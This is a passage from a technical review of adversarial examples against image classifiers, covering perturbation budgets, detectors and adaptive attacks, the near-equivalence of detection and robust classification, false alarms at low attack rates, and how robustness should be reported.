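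Wen, Rios and Itti (2020), in *Beneficial Perturbation Network for Defending Adversarial Examples*, put the limit of detection far higher. They write that larger budgets make attacks easier for people and programs to detect, but that most defence programs miss perturbations with an epsilon of up to 0.15, or 38 steps of 1/255. The general tendency is plausible, but they give no evidence for the 0.15 threshold. They ran no detector and cite no one who did, and neither their one example image at 0.3 nor their plot of their own classifier's accuracy measures detection. Kumar's test had already flagged every attacked MNIST image at a fifteenth of that threshold, though with many false alarms.

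### Detectors that look at the model's output

Other detectors look for the noise's effect on the model rather than the noise itself. In *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations*, Görnhardt, Bartels and colleagues (2026) tested one on models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on.

The model assigns each class a codeword, a string of zeros and ones, and predicts each position separately instead of outputting one score per class. Any two classes' codewords differ in half the positions. Because the positions are predicted separately, the predictions can be inconsistent with one another. The detector finds the class probabilities that best fit the predicted codeword and measures the remaining mismatch. A small second network, trained only on clean images, estimates how large a mismatch to expect for a pixel, given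 how confident the model is there. The detector then scores the image by the share of pixels whose mismatch is unusually large.

The table gives the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) on Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. AUROC is the chance that the detector scores a random perturbed image higher than a random clean one, so guessing gives 50%. Size here means the root-mean-square change in units of 1/255, where the root-mean-square change is the l2 size divided by √d.

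| Perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | 90.9 | 93.6 | 93.7 | 94.1 | 96.4 |
| PGD | 90.6 | 99.2 | 99.9 | 94.1 | 91.9 |
| Metzen attack | 61.3 | 69.6 | 80.1 | 87.7 | 91.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 51.4 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 74.8 | 91.4 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 50.2 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 70.7 | 89.1 |

At size 4, the detector scores 99.9% on PGD but only 61.4% on Gaussian noise, although the two change the pixels by similar amounts. This detector responds to damage to the model's output, and random noise does little damage at that size. A test based on perturbation energy would give the two similar scores. The Metzen attack is hard to detect for a similar reason, since it is designed to make the model mislabel cars while leaving the rest of the output unchanged.

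Because the method depends on damage, it also misses visible noise. When Görnhardt and colleagues adapted it to models that locate objects in driving scenes, it scored 49.9% on Gaussian noise of size 16, no better than guessing, and 98.4% on an attack of the same size on the same model. Attentive viewers can usually see noise of about that size.

Detection doesn't always improve as the perturbation grows. The AUROC for PGD peaks at size 4 and then falls by eight points. This may be specific to the set-up, because a simpler version of the score rose steadily for PGD on another set of street scenes, from 57.7% at size 1 to 96.9% at size 16. But AUROC also fell for an attack that makes objects vanish from the model's output, from 79.9% at size 4 to 76.4% at size 16. Görnhardt and colleagues explain that the larger perturbation makes the model more confident that the objects are background, which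 gives a detector that examines objects less information.

Earlier detectors also perform irregularly at small perturbation sizes. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) reports that, for one version of PGD under the l1 norm on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 66.2% at a budget of 5, fell to 62.6% at 10, and rose to 97.1% at 30. With the threshold set to catch 95% of attacks, the false-alarm rate was 83.6% at a budget of 5 and 12.3% at 30.

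The best detection signal can also change with perturbation size. In *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), measures of the model's uncertainty contributed most at low and moderate sizes, while a measure called closeness contributed most at high ones. Closeness did badly at small sizes partly because the attack rarely succeeded there, so there was little abnormal behaviour to detect.

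### Attackers who know about the detector

Most of the results so far come from attacks that only try to fool the classifier. An adaptive attacker also tries to evade the detector, so high detection rates against ordinary attacks are weak evidence of security. Carlini and Wagner re-examined ten detection methods in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that adversarial examples lack the special properties researchers had attributed to them. Many of the methods failed even against attackers who didn't know which defence they faced.

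The detector in *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) combines two scores. The first uses small helper networks, trained on clean images, to reconstruct a classifier's intermediate layers from its last one. A perturbation often disturbs a few layers much more than the others, which makes the reconstruction fail at those layers. The second score measures how easily the classifier's answer changes under slight transformations of the image. On CIFAR-10, the detector reached an AUROC of 99.99% against AutoAttack that was not adapted to the detector.

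Yun and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector. The table compares their detector with BEYOND, an earlier method. Each figure is the percentage of correctly classified inputs on which the attack failed, either because the classifier's answer didn't change or because the detector flagged the input.

| Detector | False-alarm rate | Epsilon 0.01 | Epsilon 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
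| Yun and colleagues | 5% | 75.4 | 33.7 |
| BEYOND | 5% | 88.4 | 13.8 |
| Yun and colleagues | 50% | 99.6 | 80.8 |
| BEYOND | 50% | 98.8 | 48.2 |

Here a larger epsilon helps the attacker. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.031 cuts protection by more than half at the 5% false-alarm rate. Even 33.7% overstates the protection, because a different attack with the same knowledge reduced it to between 20.7% and 23.4%.

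A larger budget helps an adaptive attacker because it leaves more room to compromise between fooling the classifier and evading the detector. Yun and colleagues compared the direction that best fools the classifier with the direction that most reduces their reconstruction score. The two partly opposed each other on 99.8% of 1,000 examples.

*Not the Scalar, but Its Evolution* (2026) reports a similar result on a different task, attributing generated images to their source. The software had an AUROC of 0.9999 on unaltered images. Two attacks based only on public knowledge left the AUROC above 0.995 at sizes up to 2/255 and at about 0.95 at 8/255. An attacker with full knowledge of the software reduced the AUROC to 0.31 at 1/255 and 0.15 at 8/255. An AUROC below 0.5 means the software ranks images the wrong way round more often than not.

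A larger budget never weakens the best adaptive attack, because the attacker can still use smaller perturbations. Noise of size 8/255 may be easier to detect than noise of size 1/255, but withstanding every perturbation up to 8/255 is harder than withstanding every perturbation up to 1/255. Claims that large perturbations are easy to detect usually concern the actual size of the noise, while robustness claims concern the maximum size allowed.

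Detectors with a mathematical guarantee may have to reject more clean inputs to cover a larger perturbation budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the lead that the classifier's top class has over the runner-up. Suppose an attack turns "cat" into "dog". "Dog" had no lead on the clean image, so if L limits how fast the classifier's scores can change, a perturbation of l2 size ε can give "dog" a lead of at most cLε, where c is a constant. A detector that rejects every input with a lead of cLε or less therefore catches every successful attack within the budget, however the attacker computed it.

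It also rejects clean images with a small lead, and the threshold rises in proportion to epsilon. On a standard CIFAR-10 classifier with an l2 budget of 0.5, one version rejected 93.6% of clean images. Adversarially training the classifier lowered this to 32.2%. On ImageNet, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues report detecting every attack with a false-alarm rate of 3.6%, but at an l2 budget of 0.1, which is less than a tenth of a step per value when spread evenly over a 224×224 image. These practical versions also estimate L, so the formal guarantee covers only some of the attacks they reject.

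### From a detector to a classifier

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, with unlimited computing time, detectors can handle perturbations at most twice as large as classifiers can. Detection looks easier because a detector only has to notice that something is wrong, without recovering the right answer.

The theorem concerns a model that can either name a class or reject the input. The model is robust on an image x at distance ε if it classifies x correctly and, for every input within ε of x, either gives the correct class or rejects. From any such model, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. An attacker may have moved this classifier's input, x̂, by up to ε/2 from x.

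1. Run the original model on x̂. If it names a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it does not reject, and return the class it gives there. If there is none, guess.

The search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the model accepts it. The search may find some other input x′ instead. But x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so

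‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The model is robust on x up to ε and has not rejected x′, so it must classify x′ correctly. A detector robust at 8/255 therefore yields a classifier robust at 4/255, with at least the same robust accuracy. The same argument holds for any proper measure of distance.

This classifier is impractical for large networks because step 2 requires searching an enormous space of images. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 yields a detector robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different answer anywhere within ε/2 of it. This check requires an equally impractical search and lowers accuracy on clean images.

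Tramèr used the theorem to check published claims by converting the results of 14 detectors into the classifiers they imply. For 12 of them, the implied classifier was far better than any that existed. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 81% robust accuracy at 20/255, and hence a classifier with 81% at 10/255. The best classifier Tramèr could find reached 59%. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues still reached only 74%, at the easier budget of 8/255.

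The theorem doesn't rule out an unusually good detector, because the classifier it implies is impractical and unlimited computation may make robustness easier. Tramèr replies that classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of training data rather than computation, and the construction needs no extra data. A simpler explanation for most of the 12 results is that the researchers had not tested their detectors against adaptive attacks. Results for detectors with proven robustness can't be inflated in this way, and they fit the theorem closely. One such detector has a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255, compared with 39% for a similar classifier at 4/255.

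The check can also make a high figure look plausible. When Yun and colleagues combined their detector with an adversarially trained classifier, the attack failed on at least 93.3% of correctly classified inputs at 8/255, with 5% false alarms. If the classifier is right on 85% of clean images, subtracting its errors (15%), the successful attacks (about 6%) and the false alarms (5%) leaves 74%. The check would then imply a classifier with 74% robust accuracy at 4/255, below the 79% that Tramèr lists as the best result in 2021. The 93.3% figure therefore doesn't imply a breakthrough in robust classification, though a better attack could still lower it.

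### False alarms when attacks are rare

A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% can still be wrong almost every time it raises an alarm. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 clean inputs, and the detector wrongly flags 9,999 of the clean ones.

| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
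| 50% | 1% | 50 | 9,999 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 100% | 0.1% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 100 | 100 | 50% |

Even if the detector catches every attack, 99 of every 100 alarms are false. If a larger perturbation raised the hit rate from 50% to 100%, the share of alarms that are real would only double, from 0.5% to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate a hundredfold would raise that share to 50%.

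Larger perturbations help detection most when they let a detector use a stricter threshold and still catch most attacks. In the energy test, a false-alarm rate of 0.01% requires a threshold 3.7 standard deviations above the clean average. On a 32×32 image, that threshold would catch about 2% of attacks at 1/255 but 99% at 2/255. Many detectors have much higher false-alarm rates. At the 10% rate in Kumar's test, about one alarm in 1,000 would be a real attack.

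AUROC can hide this problem because it covers all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. For the vanishing-object attack, one detector Görnhardt and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 70.6% across all perturbation sizes. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean images, the detector flagged 1.7% of attacked ones, so a flag was evidence that the image was clean.

A low false-alarm rate is also hard to verify. Yun and colleagues set their threshold by ranking the detector's scores on clean images. Guaranteeing a rate of 0.01% this way requires at least 9,999 clean images that resemble those the detector will process in use. In one of their tests, a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images flagged 5.58% of new ones from the same source. When the clean images changed severely, the old thresholds produced too many false alarms until the researchers recalibrated them.

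## Whether an attacker has to go unnoticed

Redgrave and Czajka conclude from their bird study that attacks with a small epsilon pose the greater risk. They suggest that perturbations of 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks, especially where human operators work alongside the model. The argument depends on three premises:

- People or programs notice larger perturbations more often.
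- Someone or something inspects the input.
- Noticing the perturbation prevents the harm.

If all of these hold, a success rate at a large epsilon overstates the danger, because it includes attacks that an inspector would stop. The viewer studies mostly support the premise about size, at least for noise from a single attack. The system around the model determines whether anyone inspects the input and what happens if they notice something.

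### Effective success

The argument can be written as a product:

effective success = chance of fooling the model × chance of passing inspection

An attack that fools the model on 90% of inputs but passes inspection only 20% of the time has an effective success rate of 18%. A weaker attack that fools the model on 40% of inputs and passes 90% of the time has a rate of 36%. If nobody inspects the inputs, every perturbation passes, whatever its size, so a larger budget has no downside for the attacker.

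Redgrave and Czajka's results for bird photographs give rough values for both factors. Their undefended ResNet50 fails almost completely at 1/255. Their adversarially trained ResNet50 has an accuracy of 34.63% on clean pictures, which falls to 27.79%, 22.19%, 13.37% and 4.59% at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. In the table, "fooled" is the share of originally correct answers that the attack turns into errors. The flagging rates are round numbers chosen to fit their viewer survey.

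| Budget | Flagged (assumed) | Undefended: fooled | Undefended: effective | Adversarially trained: fooled | Adversarially trained: effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 5% | 99.8% | 95% | 20% | 19% |
| 2/255 | 20% | 100% | 80% | 36% | 29% |
| 4/255 | 55% | 100% | 45% | 61% | 28% |
| 8/255 | 80% | 100% | 20% | 87% | 17% |

Against the undefended model, an attacker gains almost nothing from going above 1/255 and becomes much easier to notice. Against the adversarially trained model, a larger perturbation fools the model more often but is also more likely to be flagged. Going from 4/255 to 8/255 multiplies the number of fooled answers by 1.4, so it helps the attacker only if the chance of passing inspection falls by less than about 30%. In the table, that chance falls by more than half. The best budget is around 2/255 to 4/255, but the assumed flagging rates are too rough to determine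 which of the two is better.

These products are only illustrative, because multiplying the rates assumes that fooling the model and escaping notice are independent. Both probably depend on the picture. Noise is easy to see against a plain sky, for example. If plain backgrounds also made the model easier to fool, the true effective success would be lower than in the table, and it would be higher if they made the model harder to fool. The table also uses the same flagging rates for both models, although perturbations computed against a robust model can look different.

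A more important limitation of the table is that it assumes the attacker uses the same budget on every picture. An attacker who can check the model's answer could try 1/255 first and increase the perturbation only when it fails. Of every 100 pictures that the adversarially trained model gets right, the attack would succeed on about 20 at 1/255, 16 more at 2/255, 25 more at 4/255 and another 25 at 8/255. With the same flagging rates, 19, 13, 11 and 5 of these would pass inspection, for a total of 48, compared with 29 for the best single budget. A third of the 48 needed more than 2/255, so even when inspection works, an evaluation that stops at 2/255 misses some attacks that would succeed and pass inspection.

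An attacker who gets only one attempt at a transfer attack has to choose the perturbation size in advance, so the single-budget columns are the better guide for them.

### Attackers with no need to hide

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) found no compelling example of a real product or service that someone would want to attack and where the change had to be indistinguishable from the original. A less noticeable change often helps the attacker, by giving them deniability or letting the attack run for longer, but an attacker who can't manage one may still succeed with a more obvious change.

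In many of their examples, the people who see the altered input are on the attacker's side or have no power to intervene. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match has to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but the viewers want to watch the match and will put up with odd cropping, a large border or a film of a television screen. Spammers design their image attachments from scratch, so there is no original to compare them with. Someone using a fake face to unlock a stolen phone can show the phone anything. Malware only has to keep working, as Carlini and colleagues also note.

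Other attackers have to avoid suspicion, which is a weaker requirement than avoiding notice. Gilmer and colleagues describe a group of banned people trying to enter a building where cameras check faces and guards watch for odd behaviour. The guards don't know what the intruders normally look like, so a disguise can change a face completely as long as the result looks like an ordinary person. In several visibility studies, viewers judge whether a picture differs from its original, which doesn't measure whether such a disguise would look suspicious.

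Gilmer and colleagues call these scenarios sketches and don't claim to know every detail of the systems involved. It is also reasonable to be somewhat cautious about attacks described as real. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases and argues that some were academic demonstrations without malice and that others would not have achieved what a real attacker wanted.

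Phishing, in which criminals imitate a company's website to steal passwords, provides better evidence. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) uses data from a security company's working detector. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results for about 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. A small sample of the rest contained evasion techniques that attackers have used for decades. The researchers also searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that stemmed from adversarial examples, though the database would not include an attack that nobody noticed.

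Experts inspected those 9,000 pages because the detector was uncertain about them, not because anyone had noticed something odd. When uncertainty triggers inspection, a smaller perturbation could make inspection more likely. A minimum-norm attack leaves the input at the edge of the wrong class, where the model tends to be uncertain. A larger perturbation can push the input further into the wrong class and so avoid review. Apruzzese and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from how the company selected pages.

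Visible attacks can also fail for reasons other than being noticed. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) put stickers on road signs to hide the signs from the sign-reading systems of four commercial car models. The stickers had no effect in 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, though at least one of the other two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that had introduced the attacks.

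Wang and colleagues think the car's memory is part of the explanation. Once the car has recognised a sign, it remembers the sign until it has driven past, so even stickers that nobody notices fail if the car reads the sign correctly once. Stickers with a 90% chance of working at each of 20 independent moments would hide the sign on only 12% of approaches.

### When noticing does not prevent the harm

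A phishing page that gets past the software still has to deceive a person, so phishing also tests the link between noticing and harm. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, argue that an evaluation should therefore cover both the software and the person. They built a detector that caught 98% of ordinary phishing pages, altered phishing pages until they evaded it, and showed screenshots to 470 people. Half saw ordinary phishing pages and half saw altered ones, mixed with legitimate pages in each case. The last row of the table covers pages that criminals had used to get past a commercial detector.

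| Change to the phishing page | Share of answers that called it phishing |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Background image added | 50% |
| Row of small images added at the bottom | 53% |
| Password visible as the user types | 56% |
| Typos added | 85% |
| Various, by real attackers | 63% |

A new background changes far more of the screen than a few typos do, but it made people no more suspicious. So the idea that larger changes attract more notice holds fairly well for pixel noise, but not when comparing different kinds of change. When people explained their answers, only three of the 89 usable comments on pages with an added background gave the background as a reason for suspicion, compared with 69 of 93 for typos.

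The effective-success formula shows why an attacker might accept a conspicuous change. An ordinary phishing page has a 2% chance of evading the detector and a 49% chance of deceiving the person, so it succeeds about 1% of the time. A page with typos that has evaded the detector deceives people 15% of the time, so adding typos is worthwhile if more than about one altered page in fifteen evades the detector. Yuan and colleagues showed people only pages that had already evaded it, so their figures give the chance of deceiving a person but not the chance of evasion. Participants also knew they were looking for phishing, and people who are busy with something else would probably catch fewer pages.

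In other systems, a person can prevent the harm without noticing any perturbation. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a cheque altered so that a machine reads a larger amount than the one written on it. A bank teller who later compares the image with the transaction will see that the amounts differ, whether the noise measures 1/255 or 16/255. A driver who tricks a traffic camera into misreading a number plate also gains little if a person reviews the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues expect such a driver to prefer a spray or cover that makes the plate unreadable to people as well.

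Small perturbations are therefore most useful to an attacker when a person looks at the input but can't readily tell that the model's answer is wrong. For example, most people couldn't say which of 200 species one of the bird photographs shows, so visible noise may be their only warning. If the model labelled a bird as a lorry, they would notice the error even without visible noise.

### The simplest visible change

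If an attacker may make visible changes, a sophisticated attack with a large epsilon is harder to justify, because many crude changes also work. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a person who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down. This takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) describes a less drastic option, plain black or white stickers placed in the same position on every sign.

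A fair test compares the attack with the simplest change that would achieve the same goal. The table lists a suitable comparison for each thing the attacker may have to preserve, mostly drawn from the examples of Gilmer and colleagues.

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone | Swap the image, or try several |
| Content that people can recognise | Pirated video, banned photograph | Crop it, draw lines on it, add heavy random noise |
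| A working program | Malware | Encrypt or rearrange the code |
| An unsuspicious appearance | Face at a guarded entrance | Wear a good disguise |
| A close match to the original | Picture that an operator will examine | Random noise of the same size, or no change at all |

In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes that the model gets it wrong. This is a serious alternative to adding noise. Redgrave and Czajka's adversarially trained bird classifier misclassifies 65% of clean photographs, compared with 26% for the undefended one. An attacker who can choose which photograph to submit therefore has an easier time against the defended model, and doesn't need to add any noise that someone might notice.

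Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with the weight the others give to ordinary errors. An attacker also cares whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models, and a single gradient step finds such errors in most undefended models. Goodfellow would weight clean and attacked accuracy by how often attacks are likely to occur. For the bird classifiers, the adversarially trained model gives more correct answers overall only if at least 64% of the pictures are under attack at 2/255. For a different defence that the paper discusses, the threshold was 7.1%. This calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, but an error chosen by an attacker may do much more damage than an accidental one.

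Crude changes can be very effective even when the attacker has to preserve an image's content. Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken within its l-infinity budget of 0.3, with two attacks that leave the digit easy to read. Changing only the background pixels, with no limit on the size of the change, reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also worked, typically after six attempts.

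Jabary, Kuzhagaliyev and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Through the Mask*, tested patterns like those in hCaptcha, a service that asks website visitors to identify pictures to keep out bots. They laid semi-transparent circles, diamonds or squares over photographs that all their models had classified correctly. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three of the models lost.

| Model | Circles, 20% opacity | Circles, 50% opacity | Diamonds, 50% opacity |
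|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 19.7 | 59.9 | 68.7 |
| ConvNeXt | 15.4 | 62.1 | 34.4 |
| ViT-H-14 | 4.2 | 49.4 | 7.4 |

An overlay at 50% opacity can change a pixel value by up to half its range, about eight times a budget of 16/255. A new attack with changes this large that fooled the ResNet 60% of the time would do no better than a pattern of circles that anyone could add in an image editor. Attacks and overlays have to be compared on the same model, because overlaying diamonds lowered the ResNet's accuracy by 69 points but ViT-H-14's by only 7.

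Jabary and colleagues also combined the shapes with noise from the fast gradient sign method, which generally made the results worse. Their score rewarded image quality as well as model errors, and they used only 5 to 20 pictures per setting, so the worse results don't mean that the noise made the models more accurate. They also didn't test whether people could still identify the pictures. The shapes are a good baseline only if a viewer study confirms that people can.

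Success rates alone don't show whether a sophisticated attack is worth the effort. Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the working method that takes the fewest resources, and that researchers usually count queries to the model but leave out human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-placed team needed 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar point about network intrusion detectors, arguing that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require neither queries nor knowledge of the model.

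### Where small budgets matter

Results at a small epsilon are most relevant when a person examines the input before acting on the model's answer, would distrust a picture that looked altered, and can't easily check the answer. Software that helps doctors read medical scans could meet these conditions. The attacker also has to be able to edit the pixels of a particular scan but unable to replace it with another patient's, which is a narrower situation than papers on imperceptible attacks usually suggest. Small changes can also matter for reasons other than concealment. People who perturb their own photographs to stop image generators from imitating them, as in the study by Xu and colleagues, presumably want the pictures to still look good.

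For spam filters, malware detectors, upload filters and phone locks, limiting attackers to changes people wouldn't notice excludes many of the attacks that matter. Evaluators should allow any change that preserves the attack's purpose, and report how much better the attack does than a crude alternative. The same applies to road signs, because a car has to react before anyone could report a suspicious sticker.

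Small-epsilon tests are still informative for these systems, but mainly when the model fails them. Carlini and colleagues argue that a model vulnerable to small perturbations is almost certainly vulnerable under more realistic conditions, but that robustness to small perturbations does not imply robustness to anything else. An attacker who can make large changes can usually make small ones too, provided they can edit the input directly. An upload filter that fails at 1/255 is therefore unsafe even if nobody looks at the uploads. A filter that withstands 8/255 might still fail when someone draws a line across the picture.

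## Choosing epsilon and reporting robustness

The largest perturbation an attacker can use without being caught differs between systems, but most papers take their epsilon from earlier papers. The table lists the customary values. Scionis and colleagues use those for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as reference budgets, and the MNIST value goes back to Mądry and colleagues. The last column gives the change to each pixel value, in steps of 1/255, if the attacker spreads the budget evenly over the image (224×224 pixels for ImageNet).

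| Images | Norm | Customary budget | Even change per value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | l-infinity | 0.3 | 76.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | l-infinity | 8/255 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | l1 | 12 | 1.0 |
| ImageNet | l-infinity | 4/255 | 4 |
| ImageNet | l2 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| ImageNet | l1 | 40 | 0.07 |
| Photographs in much transfer-attack work | l-infinity | 16/255 | 16 |

An attacker who changes only a few pixels can turn four from black to white with an l1 budget of 12, or three with an l2 budget of 3.0.

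### Where the customary values came from

The l-infinity values seem to have spread mostly by imitation. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked MNIST at 0.25 in 2014. Three years later, Mądry and colleagues used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. They also released their trained models, and Croce and colleagues note that it became common to test new attacks on those models. For ImageNet, Dong and colleagues list three defences whose inventors had trained or tested them against perturbations of 16/255. Zhao and colleagues still used that size for their main comparison of transfer attacks in 2026, although Croce and colleagues had set 4/255 for their ImageNet leaderboard.

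Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) wrote in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that they knew of no stated reasons for the customary values of epsilon. Croce and colleagues do give a reason, that the true label should stay the same for every perturbation within the budget. But this sets only an upper limit, so it can't explain why researchers chose 8/255 over 6/255 or 10/255. On MNIST, the customary value of 0.3 exceeds that limit. Tramèr and colleagues altered digits by at most that much, and people gave about a quarter of them a different label.

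An epsilon that suits one set of images may not suit another. Risse and colleagues found that the smallest l-infinity distance between two images of different classes was 0.88 on MNIST, 0.27 on CIFAR-10 and 0.07 on a set of German traffic signs. They treat this distance as the smallest epsilon at which no classifier can be both accurate and robust on every image, but the midpoint argument puts the limit at half the distance, or about 34/255 on CIFAR-10 and 9/255 on the traffic signs. A budget of 8/255 is therefore well below the limit on CIFAR-10 but close to it on the traffic signs.

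### Why researchers keep them

Customary values of epsilon are useful because they make results comparable. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences that Dong and colleagues tested were meant for 8/255 and one for 2/255. If researchers reported each defence's accuracy only at the budget it was meant for, nobody could tell which defence was better.

A shared epsilon also lets readers track progress. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the model of Mądry and colleagues kept 45.8% accuracy in 2017, under a weaker attack than evaluators now use. The best model on the leaderboard of Croce and colleagues had 66.6% in 2021, and a model by Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% in 2024.

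RobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 models on its leaderboard by their accuracy under AutoAttack at an epsilon of 8/255, counting any wrong answer as a success for the attack. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves instead of relying on the model developers' figures. They also invite researchers to submit results from adaptive attacks, and publish the lowest accuracy anyone has found. In July 2026, Scionis and colleagues still described the leaderboards as using fixed budgets, and proposed to replace them.

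### Rankings that change with epsilon

Their main objection is that a ranking at one epsilon may not hold at another. Risse and colleagues had already found rankings of small CIFAR-10 networks that changed with epsilon. The table gives the accuracy of four of these networks under attack.

| Training method | 1/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
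| Wide margins and adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins under several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at 1/255, third at 4/255 and last at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that checking a few more budgets can't rule out such reversals. For any two finite sets of budgets with no value in common, they construct a dataset and two classifiers so that one classifier is more robust at every budget in the first set and the other is more robust at every budget in the second. The dataset is artificial, so the proof doesn't show how often robustness curves cross on real data.

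Scionis and colleagues looked for crossings among 30 published defences, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. They ran AutoAttack at ten budgets per norm, using 1,000 images for each model. Under l2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five ranks as epsilon varied. Under l-infinity, all 10 ImageNet models moved by at least two ranks.

These counts overstate the instability, because many of the models are nearly tied. At the usual l2 budget of 0.5, six of the CIFAR-10 models have accuracies between 64.2% and 67.3%, so a change of just over three points could move a model five places. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 65% has a standard error of 1.5 points.

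Some of the reversals are too large to be due to chance. At a budget of 0.5, a model trained against l-infinity attacks has an accuracy of 71.1%, and a model trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together has 58.9%, but the second model is more accurate at larger budgets. Under l-infinity, Scionis and colleagues report only one pair that changes order beyond the customary budget, two ImageNet models with accuracies of 53.9% and 45.2% at 4/255.

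The choice of norm can matter more than the choice of epsilon. The CIFAR-10 model that ranks first over the whole l-infinity curve ranks 16th of 20 under l2 and 14th under l1. The best model under l1 ranks 16th under l-infinity.

### Scoring the whole curve

To rank defences without choosing an epsilon, Scionis and colleagues propose the Defense Optimality Index. It resembles the optimality index for attacks, but a larger area under the robustness curve is now better. For each image, they attack every defence in a pool and record the smallest perturbation that fools it. The largest of these distances shows how well any defence in the pool protects that image. Together, the largest distances for all the images form the defence frontier. The index of a defence is

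area under its robustness curve / area under the defence frontier

Here is an invented example with two defences and five images, with distances in steps of 1/255.

| | Defence P | Defence Q | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest perturbation, images 1 to 5 | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 1, 2, 4, 14, 19 | 3, 5, 6, 14, 19 |
| Area under the curve | 6.0 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| Index | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Accuracy at 4/255 | 80% | 40% | 80% |
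| Index if the curves stop at 8/255 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 1 |

Q has the higher index although it is only half as accurate at 4/255. Its advantage comes from two images that withstand 14/255 and 19/255. If perturbations that large can change the correct answer, or if an inspector would always stop them, robustness to them has little value. Stopping the curves at 8/255 reverses the ranking, but the evaluator has to choose that limit. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that an area does not show whether a defence is better at small or large perturbation sizes, and advise users to consider which part of the curve matters to them.

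A defence's score also depends on the pool. If a third defence withstood perturbations of up to 10/255 on every image, the frontier's area would rise to 12.6 and the scores of P and Q would fall to 0.48 and 0.63. Their order would stay the same, because both areas are divided by the same number. In effect, the index ranks defences by the mean size of the smallest perturbation that fools them. The pool only sets the scale, so scores from different pools are not comparable. Scionis and colleagues have released a fixed reference pool to make scores comparable.

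The table below shows how much the index can change a ranking. It covers three of the CIFAR-10 models under l2.

| Model trained against | Accuracy at 0.5 | Rank | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | 71.1% | 4th | 0.595 | 8th |
| l1 | 62.2% | 14th | 0.739 | 3rd |
| l1, l2 and l-infinity | 58.9% | 16th | 0.604 | 7th |

The model trained against l1 attacks rises from 14th to third because its accuracy falls more slowly as the budget grows. It is the third-best model only for users who care about l2 perturbations well above 0.5.

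The index relies only on gradient-based attacks, so it can overrate a defence that masks gradients. These attacks are also slightly weaker than AutoAttack at the usual l-infinity budgets. Scionis and colleagues' combination of attacks matched or beat AutoAttack on only five of 13 defences that they had not used to design it, and it left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average. An evaluator who plots a curve with these attacks should therefore also run AutoAttack at the main epsilon.

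### Small budgets, one budget or the whole curve

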